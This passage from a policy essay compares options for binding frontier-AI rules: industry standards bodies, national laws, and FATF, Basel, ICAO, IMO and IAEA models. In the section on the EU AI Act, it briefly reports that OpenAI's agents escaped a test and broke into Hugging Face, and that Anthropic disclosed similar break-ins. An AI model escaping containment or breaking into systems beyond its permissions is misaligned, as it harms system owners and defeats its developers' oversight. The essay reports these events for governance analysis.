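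It is undecided whether the authority would also test models. Some people in the working group think the government's centre lacks the resources for this and want to add tests to the ones it already runs. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, and some in the industry fear that the authority's standards will become a barrier to entry for them.

The planned authority could help the network or sideline it. An industry body with money and engineers could turn the institutes' guidance into usable tests within months, where ISO would need years. But it could equally write its own methods, persuade American auditors to use them and present the rest of the world with a finished standard. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against letting the industry police itself because a few companies are racing for market share and investors'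 money, and Anthropic, whose chief executive is asking for restraint, is winning. The planned authority also differs from FINRA, which American law requires brokers to join and a public regulator oversees. Without a statute, a developer that disliked the new authority's standards could leave.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. He rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

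The proposed rules go well beyond any law now in force. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei sees bank supervision as a possible model for regulating the embedded evaluators. The government could stop the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds without adequate safety guarantees, even if it had not identified an immediate danger (Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026)). A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if the regulator insisted, before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

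Almost every part of a law like this would need agreed tests. Somebody would have to measure whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether it was "much stronger" than the previous one. thezvi supports the proposal but doubts that it could be enforced effectively, because a company determined to game a risk report could do so and the essay doesn't explain who would decide whether a report was good enough. Published methods would partly address this, since an auditor could at least check that a company had followed them.

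David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. He wrote that the measures "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In October he had attacked a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for counting every model above 10^25 operations as frontier. He argued that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

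He has a point about the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller companies every year, and the EU uses the same one. But legislators can fix this by also considering revenue and spending. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July, would require annual independent audits of large developers. Its heaviest duty, continuous assessment by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Even a critic of the bill, amuseonx, concedes in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that a garage start-up would not face a licensing board on its first day. But the critic worries that there will be so few verifiers that waiting for an assessment will amount to a ban.

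A revenue threshold could exempt small companies with capable models. Open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and a small company can release one. Sacks is probably right that small developers couldn't afford the full set of duties, but some of their models may soon have the capabilities that worry regulators in large developers' models.

Sacks also questioned the evaluators. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the companies to "stop pretending METR is independent" of Anthropic's investors and staff. 李 reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is on the list of possible scientific advisers to the industry's planned authority. Companies, auditors and standard-setters may therefore all draw on the same small group of people. Few people have the necessary skills, and the overlap is not evidence of bad faith.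 Methods from government institutes would be less open to this complaint, but not free of it, because the institutes recruit from the same companies.

Congress is unlikely to settle the matter quickly. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Since some Republicans also want AI rules, he thinks the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster are within reach. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

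### What national laws can do without a treaty

Working through national law has the great advantage of not requiring a treaty. The AI Act already binds American developers that sell in Europe, although the United States never agreed to it. Any other member of the network could pass a law that refers to the same test methods, and a later government could tighten the threshold without asking the other nine members.

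Laws on frontier AI differ between jurisdictions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but falls below the thresholds in California, New York and Korea. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and, from January, within 72 hours in New York. Australia is drafting its own incident rules, under which companies would report rogue agents to its signals intelligence agency, according to ASPI. Shared test methods would not remove these differences, but they would lower the cost of complying with them. A developer could run one test and send the same result to every regulator, and each would apply its own threshold. Agreeing on shared methods is probably the most useful thing the network could do for binding rules in the next few years, and it wouldn't need any new powers.

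It would do much less about models in training, which laws based on market access struggle to reach. The EU is now finding out how early in a model's development its own law applies. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed three break-ins of its own. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

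The Commission sent more questions in November and received replies on the 24th, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent questions.

Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers these tests, and four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, have said that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out and affects the European market. The Act's text partly supports the Commission,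 because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale.

Even if the courts agree with the Commission, the AI Office can act under this reading only after an agent has broken into somebody's system. If a company keeps a dangerous prototype on its own computers in California and nothing escapes, no European test applies to it.

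## International bodies that work through national regulators and markets

One way to regulate a prototype that never leaves a company's computers is to judge the laws of the country it is in. An importing government could refuse AI products from any country whose law lets companies train and use dangerous models unsupervised, even if those models are never sold. Four international bodies in finance, aviation and shipping already work roughly like this. They agree on common rules but don't send inspectors into companies. Governments write the rules into national law, and foreign regulators or private firms make international business harder for countries that fall short.

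According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people who propose such bodies as models for AI have seldom examined the comparison in detail. The comparison holds up fairly well for writing rules but is much weaker for enforcing them, because in most of these cases the United States did a large share of the enforcing.

### Networks of officials

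The American legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter gave the best-known account of such arrangements in *A New World Order* (2004). She argued that bank supervisors, environmental regulators and judges now talk directly to their counterparts abroad, instead of leaving all contact between governments to foreign ministries. Some of these networks only exchange information, while others help their members enforce existing laws or align their rules. The networks can move quickly because nobody has to ratify anything. Slaughter also took seriously the objections that officials in such networks can settle important rules out of sight of their parliaments, and that countries outside the network have to live with the results.

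An informal agreement among officials matters only if they have power at home. A bank supervisor who returns from a meeting in Basel can order a bank to hold more capital. The EU's AI Office could give similar orders to a developer, but the British and American institutes could only offer advice. The safety institutes' network is therefore more like the networks that exchange information. For it to work like a network of bank supervisors, governments would have to give the institutes regulatory powers or send their regulators to the meetings as well.

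### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the rules against money laundering, is the closest precedent because it also began without a treaty. The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, as Robert Trager (2026), co-director of Oxford's AI governance initiative, recounts in *Foreign Affairs*. Within a year its members had written forty recommendations, which are not legally binding. These include making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

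FATF's members check each other. About once a decade, a team of experts compares a country's laws with a handbook of nearly 200 pages, visits the country, and grades both the laws and how well they work. The country can dispute the draft before the full membership adopts it. A country with enough failing grades gets time to improve, and if it makes too little progress, FATF puts it on a public list. Most of these countries go on the "grey list", and the worst cases go on the "black list". By early 2023 FATF had asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

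In a 2023 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained how the mild-looking grey list puts governments under pressure. Banks must look harder at risky customers, and regulators fined them nearly $2 billion in 2021 for failures of this kind. The rules leave banks to work out who is risky, and the list is a simple answer they can put straight into their risk models. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks leave. Local banks then ask their own government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money from workers abroad also asked for it.

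The timing fits Morse's account. In 2001, fewer than ten countries had criminalized terrorist financing, and in 2009 only about 20 had strong laws against it. FATF began its current listing system in February 2010, and by about 2015 more than 100 countries had strong laws.

Researchers disagree about whether the lists cost countries money. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) argues that they do, and *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance 2021) questions this. Later statistical work found no significant link between listing and any of four kinds of financial flow, including foreign investment and lending between banks. One likely reason is that banks consult dozens or even hundreds of other lists and buy detailed profiles of individual clients. An average can hide harm to particular countries,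 but the laws spread either way, so many governments may have been reacting to a punishment they expected but did not receive.

FATF published its first blacklist in 2000, more than ten years after its founding, although its early members had explicitly rejected the idea. It has grown from 16 members to 40, but about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards, so most of them had no vote on the rules they promised to follow.

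The lists also tend to miss problems in rich member states. Between 2007 and 2015, foreign customers moved about €200 billion through the small Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, and the bank's investigators later considered a large part of it suspicious. Denmark was a long-standing FATF member and was never listed. In 2016, evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for failing to identify the real owners of American companies, but its other grades were good enough to keep it off the list. Congress eventually passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

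### The Basel Committee

Central bank governors from the main industrial countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left foreign banks unpaid. The committee's decisions have no legal force, and its members carry them out through their own laws and regulations.

The committee's first big agreement, in 1988, required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A loan to a company counted in full and a home mortgage counted at half its value, so a bank with $100 million of each had $150 million of weighted assets and needed at least $12 million of capital.

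The committee's talks moved slowly until January 1987, when American and British regulators announced a capital rule of their own. Foreign banks in the large markets of New York and London might have had to meet it, so Japan and the other members soon preferred a common rule that they could help to write. The committee agreed on one in 1988, and its members gave themselves until the end of 1992 to apply it. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted it, although most had no seat on the committee. China, India and Brazil joined only in 2009, after a financial crisis that had started in the rich members' banks.

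That crisis exposed a weakness in the committee's revised accord of 2004, which let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were. In June 2007 the British regulator allowed the mortgage lender Northern Rock to do this. Northern Rock expected to need less capital, so it announced a larger dividend. In September its customers rushed to withdraw their money. The bank's immediate problem was a lack of short-term funding, which the accord hardly covered, but the regulator had also let it use its own risk estimates to justify paying out more money. AI companies that define their own thresholds and run their own tests are in a similar position.

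The committee now grades how closely its members' rules match what they agreed. In 2014 it graded the EU's version of the latest accord "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Other members did not shut European banks out of their markets, and the EU kept most of the disputed rules for years. Banks from a small country with the same grade might have been at greater risk of being shut out.

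### Civil aviation and the 737 MAX

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is based on a treaty, the Chicago Convention, which delegates from more than 50 countries negotiated in late 1944. ICAO began work in 1947. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, the United States wanted open competition because it had a wartime lead in building aircraft, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never really settled this, and countries still trade landing rights in separate deals. But the conference's subcommittees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

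Regroup Playbook recommends the same division for AI, with safety rules in a global body and disputes over exports and computing power in smaller groups. These issues would be harder to separate in AI than in weather forecasting, where everybody benefits from a common report, because a rule that stops training at a certain threshold also determines which company stays ahead.

ICAO's council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states reject it. A state that can't or won't comply must send ICAO a notice of differences explaining how its rules depart from the standard. This makes it easy to opt out, but the convention lets other states refuse to recognize a foreign aircraft's or pilot's certificate if the rules behind it are less strict than ICAO's minimum.

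For decades, few governments checked whether other countries supervised their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began doing so in 1992, after accidents involving foreign airlines. If a country falls short, the FAA can keep its airlines out of the United States. ICAO began compulsory audits in 1999 and now publishes how well each state complies. China and the EU have adopted policies related to the FAA's (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023).

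This worked well in Thailand. In 2015, an ICAO audit found serious gaps in the country's aviation supervision, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand later that year. The Thai government set up a new regulator, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

Almost every country now belongs to ICAO, but that took time. The defeated powers and most colonies had no say at the Chicago conference, and the Soviet Union stayed away and did not join until 1970. Taiwan, which has a large airline industry, is still not a member.

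Most countries can't recheck every new type of aircraft, so they rely heavily on the regulator in the manufacturer's home country. This reliance failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. The American regulator, the FAA, certified the aircraft in March 2017 after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. New software, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Other regulators accepted the FAA's certificate with limited checks of their own. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

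China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the plane, but did so on 13 March. The European regulator then did its own review of the design and let the MAX fly again about two months after the FAA did, while China took longer.

Regulators with their own engineers could therefore refuse a product that its home regulator had approved, and Boeing had to answer their questions because it wanted to sell to their airlines. Even the best foreign regulators, however, found the MAX's flaw only after people had died. Safety institutes could provide a similar check on AI models. If the American centre declared a model safe, the British or Japanese institute could advise its own government on whether to accept that finding. This is a reason to be careful about mutual recognition, because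 institutes that simply accepted each other's results would repeat the mistake that regulators made with the MAX.

### Flags and ports

Shipowners can choose where to register a ship, and the ship has to follow the law of that country, known as its flag state. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, although few of the owners live there. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, writes the main rules on safety and pollution but leaves most enforcement to the flag state. A registry that earns its fees from shipowners has little reason to be strict. A country that wanted to attract AI data centres might also have little reason to enforce international AI rules strictly.

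Port inspections made the rules harder to escape. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled its entire cargo of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports, share the results and detain unsafe ships. They treat ships from countries outside the IMO's conventions no better than other ships, so an owner gains nothing by registering in one of those countries. They also inspect ships more often if the flag country has a bad record, which takes up the owner's time. The IMO can't enforce the rules itself, but it audits member states, and Trager and colleagues describe it as a clearing house for information that national authorities then act on.

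The IMO has also partly solved the problem of treaties going out of date. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments were slow to do the paperwork, and a series of amendments never took effect. Under the 1974 convention, a government that does not object to an amendment to the technical rules is counted as accepting it. The amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

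After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IMO used this method, called tacit acceptance, for a new security code. It adopted the code in December 2002, and the code took effect in July 2004. That is fast for a treaty, but AI companies can release several generations of models in a year and a half. Tacit acceptance might suit a list of dangerous capabilities or a rule about who must submit to testing, but the tests themselves would need a faster process.

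Traditional shipping nations tried early on to control who wrote the IMO's rules. In 1959 they kept Liberia and Panama off its safety committee, even though the founding treaty guaranteed seats to the eight countries with the most registered tonnage and both were among them. The International Court of Justice advised the next year that the exclusion had broken the treaty.

A more serious failure came in October 2025, when the IMO was due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the members voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year. Tacit acceptance does not help if a powerful state can stop the members from adopting an amendment.

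### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues based their 2023 proposal for an International AI Organization on FATF, ICAO and the IMO. The organization would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the common standards and show that it could enforce them. Under one version of the standards, a developer would need a licence for each model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's current threshold, and a separate company licence to operate at that scale. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence and would have to turn away unlicensed customers.

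Certified countries would refuse products that used AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to that country. The proposal's most original feature is that a country might have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political will, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this system the punishment would be automatic, and a government would need political will to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that the departure of a key state could lead others to leave in turn.

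Companies would deal with their own national regulator, though in smaller countries the organisation could monitor them on the government's behalf. Dealing with a national regulator would reduce the risk that foreign officials learn companies' secrets, but wouldn't remove it. To set a sensible compute threshold, for example, the organisation might need to know how efficient the latest training methods are, which companies and their home governments want to hide.

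Trager's essay of December 2026 still relies on refusing trade but puts more weight on speed. A summit or a meeting of ministers would found the body by declaration, as the G7 did with FATF. Its standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept monitoring and outside evaluation. AI that builds its own successors with little human involvement would need strict supervision and a way to stop it. Countries that complied would get better access to advanced models and computing power. The United States and China would have permanent seats in a core group that decided by consensus, though both would have to follow the rules. Trager thinks governments could set this up within months.

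The G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 may be an occasion for such a declaration. Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on an AI "pact" there, according to a Politico story that Enikos.gr relayed, though few people know what form it would take.

Trager is probably right that founding the body could be quick. Making its rules hard to ignore took much longer in every earlier case.

| Body | Began | What gave its rules force | Years between |
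|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | 1989 | First public list of countries, 2000 | 11 |
| Basel Committee | 1974 | Deadline for applying the first capital accord, 1992 | 18 |
| ICAO | 1947 | American checks on foreign regulators, 1992 | 45 |
| IMO | 1959 | Joint inspections in European ports, 1982 | 23 |

A new body could take less time than the older ones did, because it could copy methods they had to invent. An established body can also move fast when its members are frightened. FinCEN's *FATF Publications*, a US Treasury page, dates FATF's special recommendations on terrorist financing to October 2001, within weeks of the September 11 attacks. But strong laws on terrorist financing became common only after 2010.

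Trager also argues that compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. Anyone could find out whether American law requires companies to report incidents without sending an inspector to California. But published laws don't show whether a country enforces them. Denmark had laws against money laundering throughout the years when Danske Bank's Estonian branch was moving suspicious money. FATF now grades how well laws work as well as what they require, and an AI body would have to do the same. The safety institutes could help, because an institute that has tested a country's models is better placed to judge whether its regulator is doing its job.

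### Who would punish the country with the best models?

A country on FATF's list needs the world's banks more than they need it, so even the fear of losing access to them may be enough to make it change its laws. With frontier AI, the countries enforcing the rules would mostly be the more dependent side. If a certifying body refused the United States a certificate, a French company that had built its medical software on an American model would have to switch to another, while its competitors in countries outside the system carried on as before. The closest substitutes would often be open Chinese models, which are a few months behind the best American ones, and China might not have a certificate either. Those models would also be hard to keep out, because anyone can download them from the internet.

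The United States usually helped enforce the older systems. Its banking regulators helped force the capital accord on Japan, its dollar clearing system makes banks everywhere wary of money laundering, and its aviation authority was the first to check other countries' regulators. When it opposed the emissions charge in 2025, other countries backed down. Even after the 737 MAX crashes, foreign regulators grounded only that type of aircraft. They did not refuse American certification altogether, which would have meant rejecting all American aircraft because they considered the FAA a bad regulator.

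People who think other countries could still put pressure on the United States point first to chips. As the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* explains, American AI companies depend on Taiwan to manufacture their chips, South Korea for fast memory, the Netherlands for the machines that print the circuits, and Japan for specialised chemicals. Trager's proposal would have these countries refuse to supply a listed country. If they all refused to supply the United States, American developers would have great trouble expanding.

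It is difficult to imagine all the supplier countries cutting off the United States. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the pressure would build slowly and the United States would have time to respond. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the light source in the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines comes from San Diego, so Washington could cut off supplies too. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on the United States for their defence. The US government is organising the same supply chain around itself through the Pax Silica declaration, which fifteen countries have signed so far.

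*The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (Pyzyk, 2026) raises a different objection, that compute becomes a weaker basis for governance as open models spread and run on less hardware. This is a good point about the use of existing models, but training a frontier model still takes enormous numbers of chips, and the rules would mainly cover training.

Refusing cloud services would be a weak threat against the United States, because American companies own the largest cloud businesses. By Trager's estimate, the United States and China together have more than four-fifths of the world's computing power for AI. Cloud companies would be more useful as a source of information. Trager wants them to watch for and report signs that customers are breaking the rules, as banks do with suspicious payments. That could work for developers that rent their computers, but Google would be reporting on itself because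 it trains its models in its own data centres.

Access to customers is the most promising source of pressure on developers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. This would work when complying costs a developer less than leaving. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, 30 percent of it in those countries, and keeps half of that share after the cost of serving customers there. Leaving would cost it $6 billion a year. If the tests and audits cost $1 billion, it would stay and comply. If the rules also required a long pause that cost it $8 billion in business lost to rivals, it would leave. If those countries provided only 10 percent of its sales, it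 would leave over any rule that cost more than $2 billion.

By this reasoning, a large group of importing countries could probably get frontier companies to accept testing and audits, but not a serious slowdown. The figures don't include the effects of politics or customer reactions. The US government might threaten tariffs to protect its companies, as it did over shipping, and customers might object to losing the best models well before the companies gave in. Countries could hold out more easily if they had their own models to use instead.

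A company can meet LaForge and Orr's condition by itself, but under certification of countries it would also depend on its government. Anthropic could submit to every test in Europe and still lose its European customers because Congress had not passed a law. That would be hard on a company whose chief executive has asked for such a law, but it would also give American developers a strong reason to lobby for one, as banks in listed countries did. Trager believes the system would be worth starting even without the two leading powers, because their companies would not want to lose customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf.

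A compromise would be to let a company from an uncertified country keep selling if it accepted direct monitoring by the international organisation or another government. Trager and colleagues considered making such monitoring a condition of trade. They warned that it would be controversial, because countries would be applying their rules on foreign soil, and that it might make certificates less valuable. The compromise would at least treat companies willing to cooperate separately from a government that was not.

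Whatever the terms of trade, the United States and China would each still worry about the other cheating. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, the Harvard fellow Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and brakes that others could enforce, but that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident the other is doing the same. An audit of American and Chinese laws would not give either government much confidence about what was happening in the other's data centres.

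## The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency and other inspection regimes

Governments that distrust each other's nuclear programmes rely on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who visit plants, weigh the uranium and plutonium, and compare the result with the owner's records. Many people who want binding rules on frontier AI would like similar inspections. The agency's history supports building on the safety institutes, because the agency existed for more than ten years before a treaty made its inspections compulsory. But that treaty exempts the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, and rules on frontier AI would need to cover the leading countries above all.

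### An agency first, a treaty later

The first plan for controlling nuclear technology was much more ambitious than the International Atomic Energy Agency that governments eventually created. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and run every dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance.

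In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed something smaller, an agency that would spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and check that countries did not use its help to make weapons. The agency's statute took effect in July 1957. It gave inspectors access at all times to all relevant places, records and people, but only for projects that the agency assisted or that a government asked it to inspect, and few governments asked. The United States preferred to sell reactors under its own agreements, and the Soviet Union opposed international inspection until about 1963. The agency uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

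In those years the agency gained practice largely by inspecting facilities that countries had volunteered. In 1964, for example, the United States opened a commercial reactor in Massachusetts to the agency's inspectors. Suppliers also began to transfer to the agency the inspection rights in their own sales agreements.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made inspection compulsory. Every party except the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programmes. The IAEA's board approved a model text for these "comprehensive safeguards agreements" in 1971, almost 14 years after the agency's statute took effect.

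This sequence is probably the best historical argument for building on the network. The safety institutes are also learning to test models through voluntary agreements with companies, and a later treaty could make those existing tests compulsory. But the network starts with much less than the agency had in 1957, when it already had a founding treaty, a board that could vote, and its own budget and staff.

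The agency's working inspectorate made the NPT easier to carry out, but it didn't cause the treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in stopping nuclear weapons from spreading (Hatz).

Compulsory inspection still had a large gap, because inspectors mostly visited places the government had declared. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they regularly inspected Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had given them special powers.

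The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A government that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment, and must admit inspectors to undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the cloths for microscopic traces of uranium. More than 140 states have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary. These tools for finding hidden sites came 40 years after the agency's statute.

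### How inspectors count plutonium

The agency's unit of measurement is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material needed to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also sets deadlines for detecting a diversion, based on how long each material would take to turn into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
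| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Nuclear inspection is mostly bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 104.6 kg, the difference may be residue in the pipes or an error in the scales. If they find 96 kg, more than enough plutonium for a bomb is missing, and the operator has to explain where it went.

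Inspectors don't have to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, so a thief would have to empty four to get 8 kg. If inspectors pick 88 containers at random and measure them, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the four empty ones. Seals and cameras show whether anybody has opened a container between visits.

The method works less well in plants that process material in bulk. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and a measurement error of 1 percent on that is 80 kg. If the agency wanted to catch nine thefts in ten, with no more than one false alarm in 20 years, it could detect only losses of about 230 kg or more from the annual accounts, enough for nearly 30 bombs. The agency therefore takes stock more often at such plants and watches the process as it runs. Nuclear accounting is less exact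 than comparisons with AI evaluations sometimes suggest, and nuclear inspectors also have to combine several imperfect methods.

The same arithmetic explains why news reports often say that Iran had enough uranium for ten weapons if it enriched the material further. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60 percent, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, and dividing by 25 kg gives a little over ten.

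### What happens when a state breaks the rules

Inspectors report any violation they find to the agency's director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 member states. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, under the statute the board "shall report" this to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. But ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that the board has a lot of freedom over the timing. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, and then put off the report three times. On 9 September 2026 it voted to send the report, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions.

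Iran's foreign ministry blamed any "non-compliance" on the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)), but the board made its original finding the day before the attacks began. Iran did suspend cooperation with the agency because of the attacks. Inspectors have not been back to the bombed enrichment plants, and the agency doesn't know how much of the uranium survived. It believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, which by its own measure is enough for almost five weapons.

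The IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council will probably change little. A binding Council decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, and Russia and China, which both have vetoes, voted against the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

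North Korea is an even more discouraging case, because the inspectors did their job well. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency's board reported this to the Security Council the next year, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The agency has also had successes. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly dismantling six bombs, and inspectors used its production records to check that no material was missing. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote in *The UN should stop trying to be everything to everyone* (Hindustan Times) that Syria's new government has agreed to give inspectors access, and that they have resolved their questions about a site the agency had judged very likely to have been a secret reactor. In both countries, though, the government had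 decided to cooperate.

An AI agency that referred violations to the Security Council would be in a worse position than the IAEA. Russia and China can veto action against Iran, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. The trade restrictions that other international bodies rely on would at least not need the Council's approval.

The agency also has much less power over reactor safety than over weapons material. Its reactor safety standards bind only its own operations and the projects it assists, and national regulators decide which reactors may run. This matters because much of the worry about frontier AI concerns events closer to a reactor accident than to a secret bomb programme. When an AI agent breaks out of a test, for example, its developer has usually lost control of a system being built for a legitimate purpose.

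Governments tightened this system only slightly after accidents. After Chernobyl, they agreed to notify each other quickly of accidents that might spread radiation across a border, and under a 1994 convention they review each other's reports on reactor safety. In 2011, after Fukushima, the agency's director general proposed that international experts check about one in ten of the world's reactors, but governments kept such reviews voluntary. An AI agency closely modelled on the IAEA would therefore send inspectors to look for forbidden projects, but could only advise on whether a permitted model was safe.

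### Where frontier AI resembles nuclear technology

Nuclear accounting works because the material can be counted and can't be in two places at once. Chips can be counted too, and Belfield argues that training a frontier model is a physical process that needs huge buildings, expensive equipment and an electricity supply that would be hard to hide. But while plutonium taken from a store would be missing from the inventory, copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so no inventory would reveal the theft. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who compared chips with uranium in detail, acknowledge that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

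The amount of plutonium in a bomb also hasn't changed much, whereas better training methods get more out of the same chips every year, so an AI agency would have to keep revising its equivalent of the significant quantity. Belfield's proposals assume that progress will continue to come largely from more compute, and he says they would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many sites.

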